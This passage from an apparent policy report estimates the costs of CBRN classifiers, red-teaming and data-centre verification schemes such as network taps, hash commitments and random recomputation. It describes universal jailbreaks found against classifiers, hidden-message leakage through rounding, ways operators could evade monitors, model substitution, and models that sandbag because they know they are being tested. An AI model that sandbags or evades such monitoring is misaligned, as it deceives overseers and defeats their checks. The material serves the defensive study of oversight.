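| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe followed by classifier | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The 40-fold saving claimed in the paper's abstract compares the final system with the exchange classifier (150 / 3.5 ≈ 43), an intermediate design that used more compute than the system it replaced. Compared with the last-generation system, the saving is about 29-fold (100 / 3.5). The last-generation system in the table is not quite the same as the 23.7% system, because it used a smaller classifier for answers than Sharma and colleagues did.

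The improvement in refusals also depends on the starting point. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the 0.38% was an increase over an unguarded model, and the sample was too small to measure it well. In the table, refusals fell by just under a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, and the final system refused slightly more than either intermediate design. The 0.05% is still the most reliable of these figures because it comes from running the system in the background on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month, from December 2025 to early January 2026.

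Red-teaming the final system took an estimated 1,736 hours and included about 198,000 attempts, with bounties of up to $35,000. Attackers again had eight CBRN questions. The team counted a weakness as serious if one method got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Attackers found one serious weakness, after 30 hours, and no method worked on all eight questions.

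A single success is not enough to establish a rate. At the last generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, but would still have produced one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The team had also replaced half of the questions and changed the rewards since testing the older systems. Cunningham and colleagues also disclose that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, though this took substantial effort and automated tools. The evidence that the new system costs far less is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is harder to break.

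### One per cent or five

Anthropic says the new system adds roughly 1% to compute "if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic". The month-long test used Sonnet, a smaller and less expensive line of models than Opus. Amodei's figure of close to 5% for some models dates from January 2026, the month that test ended. No published source appears to reconcile the two figures.

Both figures could be right. Amodei may have been describing older classifiers that were still in service. If the previous generation added 23.7%, the two-stage cascade, at 27.8% of that cost, would add about 6.6%. The size of the guarded model could also explain the gap. Anthropic charged five times as much for Opus 4 as for Sonnet 4. If running costs differed by the same factor, a classifier that added 1% to the cost of running Opus would add 5% to the cost of running Sonnet. Without confirmation from Anthropic, a range of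 1% to 5% is safer than either figure.

For a company that spends $1 billion a year on inference, an overhead of 23.7% would cost $237 million, 5% would cost $50 million and 1% would cost $10 million. The largest amount could plausibly affect the company's prices, but ordinary efficiency improvements could offset the smallest. Amodei suggests that companies might share such advances with one another, and Anthropic has published enough of its design for a competent rival to avoid the most expensive versions.

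### Figures from other developers

Google's published work on probes concerns requests for help with cyberattacks rather than CBRN weapons. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They relied on the probe alone when its score was very high or very low, and sent all other cases to a language model. The combination made slightly fewer errors than the language model alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost. If checking everything with a comparable model doubled the cost of inference, the combination would add about 2%, but the paper does not report the overall added cost for Gemini.

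In the same work, probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones. Training them on long prompts instead cost more than ten times as much, so the team redesigned the probe. Google has since deployed probes of this kind against cyberattacks. Attackers who adapted their prompts to the defence still succeeded about as often as before.

OpenAI reported in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) that safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total compute in some of its launches. That adds 19% to the compute used for everything else, which is close to Anthropic's 2025 figure. However, the 16% covers every kind of harm, and OpenAI uses the same tool to check generated images and video. It may also be a temporary peak, because OpenAI tends to start a launch with strict rules and heavy checking, then adjusts the rules as it learns more about the risks. For biology, small, fast classifiers pick out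 the relevant conversations, and a slower model then reasons through OpenAI's written policy to decide how to handle them. The published figure does not separate out the compute used for this step.

OpenAI released open-weight versions of that slower model, which other companies can use without paying for a licence. A smaller developer could therefore begin screening without building its own system, though OpenAI says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples may do better.

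These figures all come from American companies, and costs could differ at Chinese developers. When a developer releases a model's weights, whoever runs the model pays for the screening.

### Costs outside the compute bill

Screening also requires staff to review flagged exchanges. Suppose the company with the $1 billion inference bill spends one cent on each exchange. It then handles 100 billion exchanges a year, and a flag rate of 0.05% produces 50 million flags. If staff read one flag in ten, at two minutes each, they would need about 167,000 hours a year, the work of some 93 people. At $100,000 per person, that comes to about $9 million, nearly as much as the computing for screening would cost at 1% of the inference bill. All the inputs except the flag rate are guesses, and a company could read far fewer flags. But cheaper classifiers would reduce this staff cost only if they also raised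 fewer flags.

The software around the classifier also needs upkeep. During the 2025 tests, one apparent universal jailbreak exploited a fault in the service that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Cunningham and colleagues conclude from similar experiences that companies must test the whole service repeatedly, since a bug can make even a perfect classifier ineffective. Anthropic's biology filters were off for contractors for 11 months, which suggests that such faults can easily go unnoticed.

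Vetted access for biologists, which Anthropic began to widen in September 2026, adds to the cost. Staff have to check each applicant's identity, employer and project, repeat the check when people change jobs, and look for shared or stolen accounts. If 50,000 researchers applied and each case took two hours of staff time at $75 an hour, the first round would cost $7.5 million. Researchers would also have to complete paperwork and wait for approval, and a student or the founder of a small company might find it hard to qualify.

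Checking only credentials would cost less but would miss some of the users of greatest concern. The users Anthropic banned that same month over possible bioweapons work were working scientists, so the company would need to examine projects as well as qualifications, and keep monitoring people after approving them. This work is slow and requires staff who understand the biology. A small developer would have to pay for much the same expertise as a large one while spreading the cost over fewer customers.

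Lost customers may be the largest cost, and a low average refusal rate can hide it. If biologists make up 1% of traffic and receive all the refusals, an average of 0.05% means the system refuses 5% of their requests. Some evidence suggests that refusals fall unevenly. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe, used alone, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. The 0.05% figure also predates the wider restrictions on Claude Fable 5.

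If the company in the example earned $2 billion a year from its $1 billion of inference, losing 1% of its business would reduce revenue by $20 million and inference costs by $10 million. The net loss of $10 million would equal the computing cost of the classifier at 1%. Such a company could therefore gain more by making the classifier more accurate on harmless biology than by making it free to run.

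## How data-centre monitoring works and what it costs

A lab pays for filtering, refusal training and classifiers whether or not anyone else knows about them. A government that wants every lab to pay for them also needs someone outside the labs to check, which costs more money. Data-centre monitoring is the most demanding kind of check. Its designers mostly have agreements between rival states in mind, so they plan for bad faith on both sides. The operator (the company or government that runs the chips) may try to hide work, and the verifier (the party that checks) may try to steal the operator's models and data.

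Under any such scheme, the verifier has to check whether the work an operator declares is what the operator claims, and whether the operator is also doing work it has not declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides each check into two steps. For declared work, the verifier first confirms that a model or an answer really came from the code and data the operator named, then tests whether these have the properties the rule requires. For undeclared work, the verifier accounts for all the chip time in the data centres it knows about, then has to rule out others, because even complete records from known data centres can't show whether the operator has a secret one.

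Baker and colleagues consider only work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. A scheme limited to work on that scale would not cover most universities and small companies.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues drew on a literature review and 18 expert interviews to set out six kinds of evidence, which they call layers. Any one layer, if complete, could in principle verify compliance alone. They would combine several so that a cheat who got past one would still have to get past the others.

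| Layer | What it sees | How ready it is | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features built into chips | The code a chip runs and traces of its activity | Simple versions are common, but rival states could not yet rely on them | A supplier hides a flaw in the chip, or older chips lack the features |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips, or in and out of the building | Similar devices are on sale, but complete systems are at the pilot stage | Data bypasses the tap, or carries hidden information through it |
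| Analog sensors | Power use and other physical signs of how hard the chips are working | Meters exist, but the analysis needs research | Readings are too imprecise, or fit more than one kind of work |
| Whistleblowers | Whatever staff know, including the existence of secret sites | Ready to use | Few people know, and those few stay loyal or afraid |
| Interviews | Gaps and contradictions in what staff say | Ready to use | Staff lie convincingly |
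| National intelligence | Whatever agencies learn from informants, intercepted messages and computer networks | Already in use | Agencies miss the violation, or cannot prove it to anyone else |

Features built into the chips would give the closest view. One, secure boot, lets a chip start only with approved software. Another, Confidential Computing, protects data while the chip works on it and can produce a signed statement of which code is running. But the verifier then has to trust the chip. In one experiment, researchers hid a malicious change in a chip by altering the chemical treatment of its silicon without changing its layout. Even an electron microscope would have had trouble finding the change. Cankaya describes this case in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* and adds that arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that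 both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

Power meters avoid that problem, since they sit outside the chip, but they measure only how much power the chips draw. The verifier uses the readings to estimate how much work the chips did, then checks whether the declared jobs account for all of it. If 10,000 chips run for a 30-day month, they provide 7.2 million chip-hours, and a 4% error in the estimate could conceal 288,000 chip-hours of undeclared work. Over a year that would come to about 3.5 million, a sixth of the 90-day training run in the worked example above. The verifier therefore needs accurate models of how much power each kind of work should draw, and these do not exist yet.

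The layers that depend on people need little new technology. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes the most ready to use, though their value depends on how many people a violation involves and how loyal those people are. Interviews might become more useful if lie detection improved, but a government could also abuse it. Intelligence agencies can work without the other side's consent, but their findings are hard for third parties to verify. Cankaya cites the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons as a warning against acting on ambiguous signs.

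### From network tap to verdict

Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes one complete scheme that uses network taps and hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, and nobody can feasibly find different data that gives the same one. Someone with only the hash cannot work out the data, but can later confirm that a copy of the data is genuine.

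With one user's request as the example, Cankaya's scheme runs as follows:

1. **Capture.** The request enters a group of servers through an optical fibre, and the model's answer leaves the same way. A tap on the fibre copies everything that passes, without distinguishing this request from the rest of the traffic.
2. **Commitment.** The tap calculates a hash for each small group of data packets and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The operator keeps the data, along with a log of which hashes belong to which job. Any later change to the data would no longer match the verifier's hashes.
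3. **Random sample.** Days or months later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The operator must supply the matching data to an isolated set of computers inside the data centre. If the data is missing or gives a different hash, the operator has failed the check.
4. **Recomputation.** These computers run the job again with the model and settings that the operator declared. The machine that does the heavy calculation never sees the original answer, so it cannot simply copy it.
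5. **Comparison.** A simpler and more secure machine compares the new answer with the recorded one. Other software then examines whether the job obeyed the rule, for instance by using an approved model.
6. **Release.** The operator, the verifier and a third party each have their own machines in the room. A result leaves only if all three sets agree, and it normally consists of little more than the hashes of the jobs that passed.

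In this scheme, neither side has to trust the other's chips. A splitter, made by fusing two glass fibres, sends the same light to both parties, so the operator can see and recalculate every hash the verifier receives. Both sides can inspect the splitter under a microscope, which they could not usefully do with a processor.

The operator might still try to slip information past the tap. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device that sits where traffic enters and leaves the data centre. Senders can fill some fields of a network message freely, so the device overwrites those fields with random numbers. To prevent either side from choosing these numbers alone, each commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two. It also holds messages briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so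 that their timing carries almost no information.

Rounding complicates recomputation. AI chips round as they add up many numbers, so the last digits depend on the order of the additions. That order can change with the number of requests a chip handles at once, and a tiny difference sometimes changes a word in the answer. A verifier who tolerates such differences leaves room for hidden messages, which Cankaya and colleagues estimate at about 0.1 bits per token. A data centre with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could then leak 40 million bits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that the operator controls every answer and runs the chips at full capacity.

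The remedy is to record everything that affects the rounding, including the type of chip, the software and the number of requests in each batch. Cankaya has used this method to reproduce a 4-billion-parameter model's calculations exactly, though the prototype is slow. Unless calculations can be replayed exactly, the ability to hide messages in the answers remains by far the largest known gap in the design.

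### Where to put the taps

Taps at the edge of the data centre intercept requests, answers and instructions from staff. Taps on the storage network show which models and training data the chips load. Taps on the links between chips show the calculations themselves, but these links carry far too much data to record in full. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) gives the example of a unit of 256 Nvidia H100 chips. When serving customers, the unit sends less than 1 gigabit per second to the outside world. Its links to other units can carry 204,800 gigabits per second, so Cankaya would record a random 0.01% of that traffic.

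Training is harder to monitor than inference. A few hundred chips can serve a model by themselves, and a tap around them catches the requests and answers. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange updates to the model, so the verifier must either treat the whole cluster as one unit or tap the faster links inside it. Some of those links are copper, which a glass splitter cannot tap. Monitoring them would probably require help from the manufacturers and at least a year before production could start.

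### How many random checks are enough

Recomputing every job would roughly double the computing bill, so the verifier checks a sample. If a share *p* of recorded jobs breaks the rule, a single random check misses with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* checks find at least one violation is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 1% of jobs are in violation, 300 random checks have a 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one violation. This chance doesn't depend on the total number of jobs, so 300 checks work as well for a data centre that handles a billion jobs as for one that handles a million. This is why sampling can be so cheap.

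Rarer violations take more checks to find. If one job in 1,000 breaks the rule, a verifier has only a 26% chance of finding a violation with 300 checks, and needs about 3,000 to reach 95%. The checks can be spread over repeated audits. An operator who kept cheating at that rate would have only about a 5% chance of escaping ten separate audits of 300 checks each. Cankaya thinks this favours the verifier, because a state that wants to stay in an agreement while breaking it has to avoid detection every time.

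The formula assumes that a check always recognises a violation. If checks recognised only half of violations, and 1% of jobs were violations, 300 checks would catch at least one 78% of the time instead of 95%. Technical faults can also make honest jobs fail. If this happens to one honest job in 1,000, a batch of 300 checks produces at least one false alarm 26% of the time, or about once a month if audits are weekly. Cankaya wants both sides to agree beforehand on how they will investigate a failure, since a verifier who treated every fault as cheating would soon wreck the agreement.

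Random checks can also miss a large number of violations. Cankaya's example is a fleet of 200,000 chips that answers about 17 billion requests a day. If 11,000 random checks all come back clean, the verifier can be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests broke the rule, but that could still be nearly 5 million requests. The method is good at catching an operator who routinely runs an unapproved model. However, its chance of finding one forbidden exchange in a day's traffic is less than one in a million, which is a serious limit where a single answer could do the harm.

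Above all, the record has to be complete. A random sample can include only recorded jobs, so if 1% of the work goes unrecorded, no number of checks will find it. The verifier must ensure that every cable out of the servers passes through a tap, and watch for added cables. Cankaya would also fill the servers' memory with random data from time to time and demand random pieces of it back quickly. A server that can return them has no space left for a hidden program. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* also proposes enclosures, sensors, jamming equipment and unannounced inspections to prevent the servers from communicating by radio or other physical signals.

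### Why the number of sites to watch is growing

All of this applies only to data centres that the verifier knows about. Operators once had to put the chips for a large training run in one place, because the chips exchange so much data. Newer methods of distributed training let them train one model across several sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that a large run could be split across several sites with about 5,000 chips each. They expect mainly cheats to do this. Honest labs would still prefer a few big data centres, so the places where legal training happens would be a poor guide to where illegal training might occur.

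Better algorithms also increase the number of sites the verifier must monitor, since they let a lab reach the same ability with less compute. If the compute needed for a given model halved every year, the training run in the worked example would need only 1,250 chips after three years, down from 10,000. A rule that exempted sites with fewer than 5,000 chips would then miss it even without distributed training. The verifier could lower the limit, but it would then have to watch many more buildings and more companies with no interest in building advanced models.

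One response is to restrict the connections between groups of chips. Serving a model to customers requires sending little data, as the 256-chip unit shows, while training across several groups requires sending a lot. For a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes per parameter, each full exchange of updates is 200 gigabytes. Over a link limited to 1 gigabit per second, that takes about 27 minutes, so 100,000 exchanges would take about five years. Distributed training methods that exchange less data would need less time.

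Scher and Thiergart think engineers could set such limits with minor changes to existing equipment and without seeing the operator's code. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments on AI chips in which such limits separated training from inference. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes a similar retrofit but claims only that the limits would make it extremely inefficient to train a model larger than today's biggest. A determined state might still pay for the inefficiency.

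### Tracking chips instead of buildings

Scher and Thiergart would monitor data centres but concentrate on the chips, which they expect to be the more reliable target. A secret data centre may be hard to find, and with distributed training its size reveals less about its purpose. Advanced AI chips come from a narrow supply chain with few manufacturers. If the verifier knows how many chips leave the factories and where each one goes, it can tell that chips are missing even if it can't find the data centre that holds them.

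The simplest method needs no new technology. Inspectors visit each declared data centre, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. Scher and Thiergart say this could begin at once if governments allowed the visits.

The other method locates a chip by having servers at known places send it a query and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the query cannot be more than 1,000 kilometres away. That is precise enough to indicate a country or region without revealing the building. But each chip proves its identity with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. The chips would therefore need better protection against tampering than most now have.

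Both methods must start with a complete count of existing chips. A country that had already bought or smuggled in thousands of chips could leave them out of its declaration, and later monitoring of factories would not reveal them. Export controls make the count easier by keeping chips in fewer countries, which also reduces the number of governments that have to take part.

### What the equipment and staff would cost

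No government has bought a complete monitoring system, so every cost figure is an estimate. The best estimates come from Cankaya's study of network taps, which covers the cost of parts more fully than the cost of labour. He calculates that monitoring the edge of a data centre with 200,000 chips would take about 150 programmable chips at $5,000 each and 300 optical transceivers at $450 each, even with 100 times the traffic he expects. The parts would cost $885,000, or about 0.01% of the $9.3 billion cost of xAI's Colossus 1, the data centre he uses for comparison. Germany's main stock exchange already uses 60 similar devices to record trading traffic.

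The table applies the published percentages to a data centre that costs $9.3 billion. The figures for trusted machines and inspectors are assumptions, because nobody seems to have published an estimate for either.

| Item | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Taps at the edge | Parts only | $0.9 million |
| Taps on the storage network | 0.3% to 0.5% of the data centre's cost | $28 million to $47 million |
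| Taps between chips, on optical links only | 0.2% to 1.5% | $19 million to $140 million |
| Enclosures, sensors and jamming | Parts, below 1% according to MIRI | Up to $93 million |
| Trusted machines | 100 chips at $47,000 each, including the equipment around them | $4.7 million |
| Inspectors and guards | 50 people at $150,000 a year, enough to keep about 10 on duty at all times | $7.5 million a year |

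At the top of these ranges, the full system would cost about $290 million in its first year, or 3% of the cost of the data centre. A system with taps only at the edge would cost up to $106 million, most of it for enclosures and sensors. Cankaya's target is for the whole system to cost less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. Both versions would meet the 10% target, but neither would meet the 1% target unless the enclosures cost much less than their upper limit.

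The operator also has to store the recorded traffic. By Cankaya's figures, 200,000 busy chips would send out about 6.5 petabytes a day. Nearly all of that is repetitive formatting around single words, so it should compress to a small fraction of its size.

The price of the trusted machines depends on how the verifier checks the work. Three racks might be enough to recompute the work, since the machines handle only a sample and no customer is waiting for the results. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let the operator prove that a calculation was correct without revealing the data, could replace the machines. One published system takes 803 seconds on a single chip to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips, or 0.05% of a 200,000-chip fleet, could produce the 11,000 daily checks described earlier. For a model 100 times larger, each proof would take about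 ten times as much computing.

A trusted verification room may be harder to build than to pay for. Scher and Thiergart call computing facilities that all sides trust "a tall order". On a related problem, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) finds that proven technology is enough to build data centres that protect models from the most capable states. But those data centres are designed to keep outsiders away from the owner's model, while a verification room also has to admit the outsider's own machines.

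### Slower chips and exposed secrets

Monitoring at the edge should hardly slow the service. The device that Cankaya and colleagues designed would delay messages by 10 to 100 milliseconds, which few chatbot users would notice. Filling the servers' working memory takes tens of minutes, and filling their built-in disks takes several hours. If a full check took six hours once a month, the chips would be unavailable 0.8% of the time. A data centre that earns $200 million a month would then lose $1.6 million a month.

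Limits on connections could be more expensive for some labs. A lab that now moves chips between training models and serving customers would have to reserve a separate group for each, and some chips would sit idle when demand changed. Nobody appears to have measured this cost. It would probably be small for a company that only serves finished models and larger for one that also trains them.

Operators may worry more about exposing secrets than about any of these expenses. The trusted room processes model parameters, training data and customers' requests in readable form, and some of its machines belong to the verifier. Cankaya argues that leaking even a few bits could matter there. A malicious machine might send a signal by deliberately causing a disagreement, so he would start an investigation once the number of faults passed a set limit.

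The possible loss from a stolen model is hard to estimate. In the worked example, training compute cost $86 million, so a 1% chance of theft would mean an expected loss of $860,000. But the theft could also help a rival catch up, which could cost the lab far more than the compute. An operator might therefore reasonably refuse a monitoring system with a tiny chance of a leak, even if the equipment were free.

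### Lead times, pilots and the price of delay

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that most verification methods other than inspections still needed years of research. They also thought engineers could design and test one kind of retrofit in less than two years. It would put a secure processor next to each AI chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. The processor could then compare the chip's memory with the declared work. Cankaya asks designers for a system that a government could install within weeks or months, but nobody has yet met that requirement.

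Nearly two years after that forecast, the most advanced public projects seem to be pilots on a few racks. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two of them. Amodo, an engineering firm, is building a recomputation system with network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a testbed of H100 servers in which a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring. The team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures, which should make those results more credible than a developer's own tests. Neither project appears to have published its costs.

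The edge device that Cankaya and colleagues designed is at an earlier stage. So far they have simulated it in software, at about 39 megabits per second. A single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits per second, over 2,500 times as much. Other researchers have built devices that remove hidden messages at that speed, though not for two parties who distrust each other. Cankaya and colleagues think a demonstration of their device would take a small team of engineers a few months, and that the parts would cost less than the labour.

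If monitoring delayed a data centre's opening, the delay could easily cost more than the monitoring equipment. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt data centre in the United States and found that opening a year late would cost over $500 million across its lifetime, or about $42 million a month. That is nearly 50 times Cankaya's estimate for the edge taps of a larger data centre. Short delays cost more per month because the first months of lost revenue add the most to the total. In the same model, a three-month delay costs $178 million, or $59 million a month.

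Phillips-Robins and colleagues were writing about delays from slow permits and grid connections, so their figures apply to monitoring only if the operator has to wait for it to be installed before switching on the chips. If installers fitted the taps during construction, there might be no delay. Shutting down a running data centre would be worse than opening it late, since at full capacity it earns nearly $200 million a month. The installers could limit the loss by working on one group of servers at a time. If each group were out of service for two days, the data centre would lose about 0.5% of a year's revenue, or $13 million.

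## What monitoring can show about a CBRN safeguard

Researchers designed most data-centre monitoring to catch large secret projects. A CBRN safeguard uses so little compute that a lab could leave it out without noticeably changing its power use or chip-hours.

Refusal training takes the least compute of these safeguards. Huang and colleagues' refusal training took ten minutes on eight chips, or about 1.3 chip-hours. The training run in the worked example took 21.6 million chip-hours, about 16 million times as many. A lab could use a thousand times as much compute on refusal training as Huang and colleagues did and still be far below the 4% error that a verifier might have to accept from power readings. Data filtering, at 0.83% of training compute, would also fall within that error, as would most classifiers, at 1% to 5% of inference compute. A lab that skipped all three could use the spare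 chip time for other work and leave the totals unchanged.

The verifier therefore has to examine the models, data and code themselves. "This lab applies CBRN safeguards" is really five claims:

1. The lab trained the model on the data it declared, using the steps it declared.
2. The finished model passed a CBRN test.
3. The model that customers use is the one that passed.
4. A classifier checks every exchange.
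5. No unguarded copy is running elsewhere.

### The declared data and training steps

To support the first claim, the lab gives the verifier hashes of its training data, its code and its checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The verifier picks two neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training between them on trusted machines and compares the result with the later checkpoint. Scher and Thiergart suggest this method for an agreement under which countries filter hazardous subjects out of their training data. They warn that the countries would first have to define those subjects, and that doing so could spread dangerous knowledge. The verifier also needs the model's parameters and training data in readable form, and few labs would willingly expose either.

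Random sampling works less well for training than for customers' requests. Suppose a lab divides training on 550 billion tokens into 10,000 segments and secretly adds 305 million tokens of hazardous text, the amount that O'Brien and colleagues used when they tried to undo their filter. The extra text would fill five or six segments. Repeating 300 segments would take 3% of the original training compute and have about a 15% chance of including any of the hazardous text. For a 95% chance, the verifier would have to repeat roughly 42% of the training.

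Refusal training may be short enough to repeat in full. But in reinforcement learning, a model generates its own practice answers partly at random, so an exact repeat is possible only if the lab recorded every random choice.

Even perfect records show only what a lab did, and a lab could honestly apply a filter that works poorly. Baker and colleagues distinguish between confirming that a lab followed a technical rule and showing that the rule achieves its purpose, and they leave the second problem to others.

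### Testing a model inside secure hardware

A CBRN test involves two sets of secrets. The lab wants to protect its model, and the tester wants to protect the questions, because a lab that knew them could train the model to pass. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose running the test in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read or alter what happens inside. Their procedure works like this:

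1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the questions and the test software.
2. The sealed environment starts up and issues a signed statement of the code it is running. The lab and the auditor check the statement against a published version.
3. The lab encrypts its model and the auditor encrypts the test, so that only the sealed environment can open them.
4. The environment runs the test and publishes a single overall score in a public log, together with hashes of the model and the test.

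The prototype ran three general tests, none of them about CBRN weapons, on a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The prototype generated 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary AI chip. Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of the AI chip, but this figure leaves out the cost of the sealed environment. At the paper's prices, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 inside the environment, about 48 times the $0.12 they cost on the AI chip.

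Even that would be affordable for a test, since running the prototype on 1,000-token answers to all 542 BioTIER prompts would take more than three days but cost about $31. The size of the model is a bigger obstacle. The prototype used ordinary processors, and Schnabl and colleagues had to compress the model to fit. They expect a version on AI chips to cut the overhead to about five times, but the secure mode of Nvidia's H100 then worked on only one chip at a time, and a leading model needs many.

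Compression could also make a dangerous model look safe. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge and the full model scored 58.9%, though part of the gap came from a difference in how much text each could process. If a lab tested only a compressed version, it might score below a danger threshold that the full model would cross.

Both sides also have to trust the company that makes the secure hardware. They could repeat the test on several makers' machines and compare the scores, but then a flaw in any one machine could leak the model. Scher and Thiergart consider secure evaluation nearly solved in theory, but doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-funded government.

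### How a model can pass the wrong test

A secure test may still measure the wrong thing. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* lists the Virology Capabilities Test among the three public tests that labs use most often. The test consists of written problems, and Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial suggests that a high score on such problems doesn't establish that a model is dangerous. A low score is more reassuring, unless the tester failed to elicit the model's full capability.

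Testing what a model knows is also different from testing whether it refuses. If a model refuses every hazardous question, its refusals don't show what it knows, so developers often measure knowledge on a version without refusal training. That version has a different hash from the released one, so the verifier needs evidence that the two differ only in refusal training. Scher and Thiergart suggest a tamper-proof record of every change to the model, which could show that only a few changes separate two versions.

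A lab could also train its model to do badly on tests on purpose, which is called sandbagging. Some models may sandbag without the lab intending it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists models' awareness that they are being tested among the main limits of testing a finished model. One remedy is to retrain the model briefly on the subject of the test and see whether its score jumps. This requires much more access than asking a fixed list of questions, and Scher and Thiergart think inspectors in a mutually trusted data centre might manage it more easily than software in a sealed environment. They also warn that it may be impossible to reliably rule out sandbagging in very advanced models.

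### Whether customers get the tested model

A verifier with access to the servers can settle the third claim by comparing hashes. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the sealed environment that serves customers looks up the tested model's hash in the public log and loads only the model that matches it. Customers can also get a signed statement that links the answer they received to the model's test score. As an example of what verification technology could establish, Amodo gives the similar claim that the model in service has passed certain tests.

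Frequent updates complicate the comparison. Even a harmless change to the parameters produces a new hash, and Scher and Thiergart note that developers often modify a model between outside testing and release. A strict rule would require a new test after every change. A looser rule could allow changes up to some limit, but a small amount of retraining can be enough to remove refusals.

Customers without access to a provider's servers can only study the model's answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes ways a provider might cheat them, such as serving a smaller model, a compressed version, a model from another family or a retrained variant. The retrained variant is the most worrying for CBRN safeguards because it could answer ordinary questions almost exactly as the tested model does.

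*API-TAIL* (2026) addresses a harder version of the problem, in which the provider substitutes another model for only some of the answers. Honest providers use different settings, such as how randomly the model chooses its next word, and these differences shift a whole batch of answers together. A substitute produces individual answers that remain unlikely for the claimed model whatever the setting. The method calculates how likely the claimed model is to write each answer, adjusts for one setting across the batch, and counts the answers that still look unusual. The researchers tested it on 143,955 responses from 26 honest services and seven that ran substitutes.

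This calculation requires a copy of the claimed model. The honest services in the experiment ran open-weight models. For a closed model, the lab would have to lend the auditor a copy or do the calculation in secure hardware. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) concludes that methods based only on a model's answers or style often fail against realistic substitution, and that many of the alternatives need access that customers don't have.

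### Whether the classifier runs on every exchange

Scher and Thiergart describe a classifier for use between rival countries. One country writes it, and the other runs it on every request and answer. The classifier outputs only "permitted" or "not permitted", which limits what the first country can learn. The second country can't examine how it works, which makes it harder to evade. A committee from several countries could examine the blocked exchanges on isolated machines. Scher and Thiergart estimate that such a classifier would take one to two years to develop and cost less than 10% of what inference costs.

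They also argue that monitoring could miss most violations and still be useful. If it caught only one hazardous request in 20, a project that needed 100 such requests would have a 99.4% chance of being flagged at least once. This calculation suits a treaty, where a single proven violation would have serious consequences, better than a CBRN safeguard, where the classifier has to block the answer rather than detect it afterwards. The calculation also assumes that misses are independent, which may be wrong because a jailbreak that works once may work again.

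To confirm that the classifier ran, the verifier needs a complete record of exchanges and a classifier result for each one. It can then recompute a sample to check that the results are genuine. A stronger version would stop the chips from answering without a signature showing that the approved classifier had read the request, but Scher and Thiergart think this would probably need more secure chips. Anthropic's latest design is harder to check by recomputation because its probe reads the main model's activations, so the verifier would have to run the main model too. A foreign classifier that read only text would lose most of the savings from the probe.

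A check on a CBRN safeguard has to cover exchanges with contractors, 133 million of which Anthropic failed to screen over 11 months. An internal setting had turned off both blocking and logging, so the company's usual reviews could not find the gap. Constantin reports that about 50,000 people had access to the contractor platforms, and that the outside vendors responsible for vetting them had not adequately screened many of them. According to a news report on the investment platform Webull, Anthropic found no evidence of misuse but acknowledged that similar gaps might exist elsewhere.

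An independent record might have exposed the gap quickly. If the company handled 100 billion exchanges a year, as in the earlier example, the 133 million unscreened ones would make up about 0.15% of the total over those 11 months. Checking about 2,100 exchanges at random would have given a 95% chance of finding at least one that was unscreened. But the record would have had to include the contractor platforms, because a verifier who monitored only the public service would have missed the gap.

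Some exceptions are deliberate. Anthropic said in 2025 that it let some users work without the classifiers after manually checking their organisations and security. The fourth claim should therefore cover every exchange except those of users on a declared exemption list, and the verifier also has to check that list.

### Whether an unguarded copy exists

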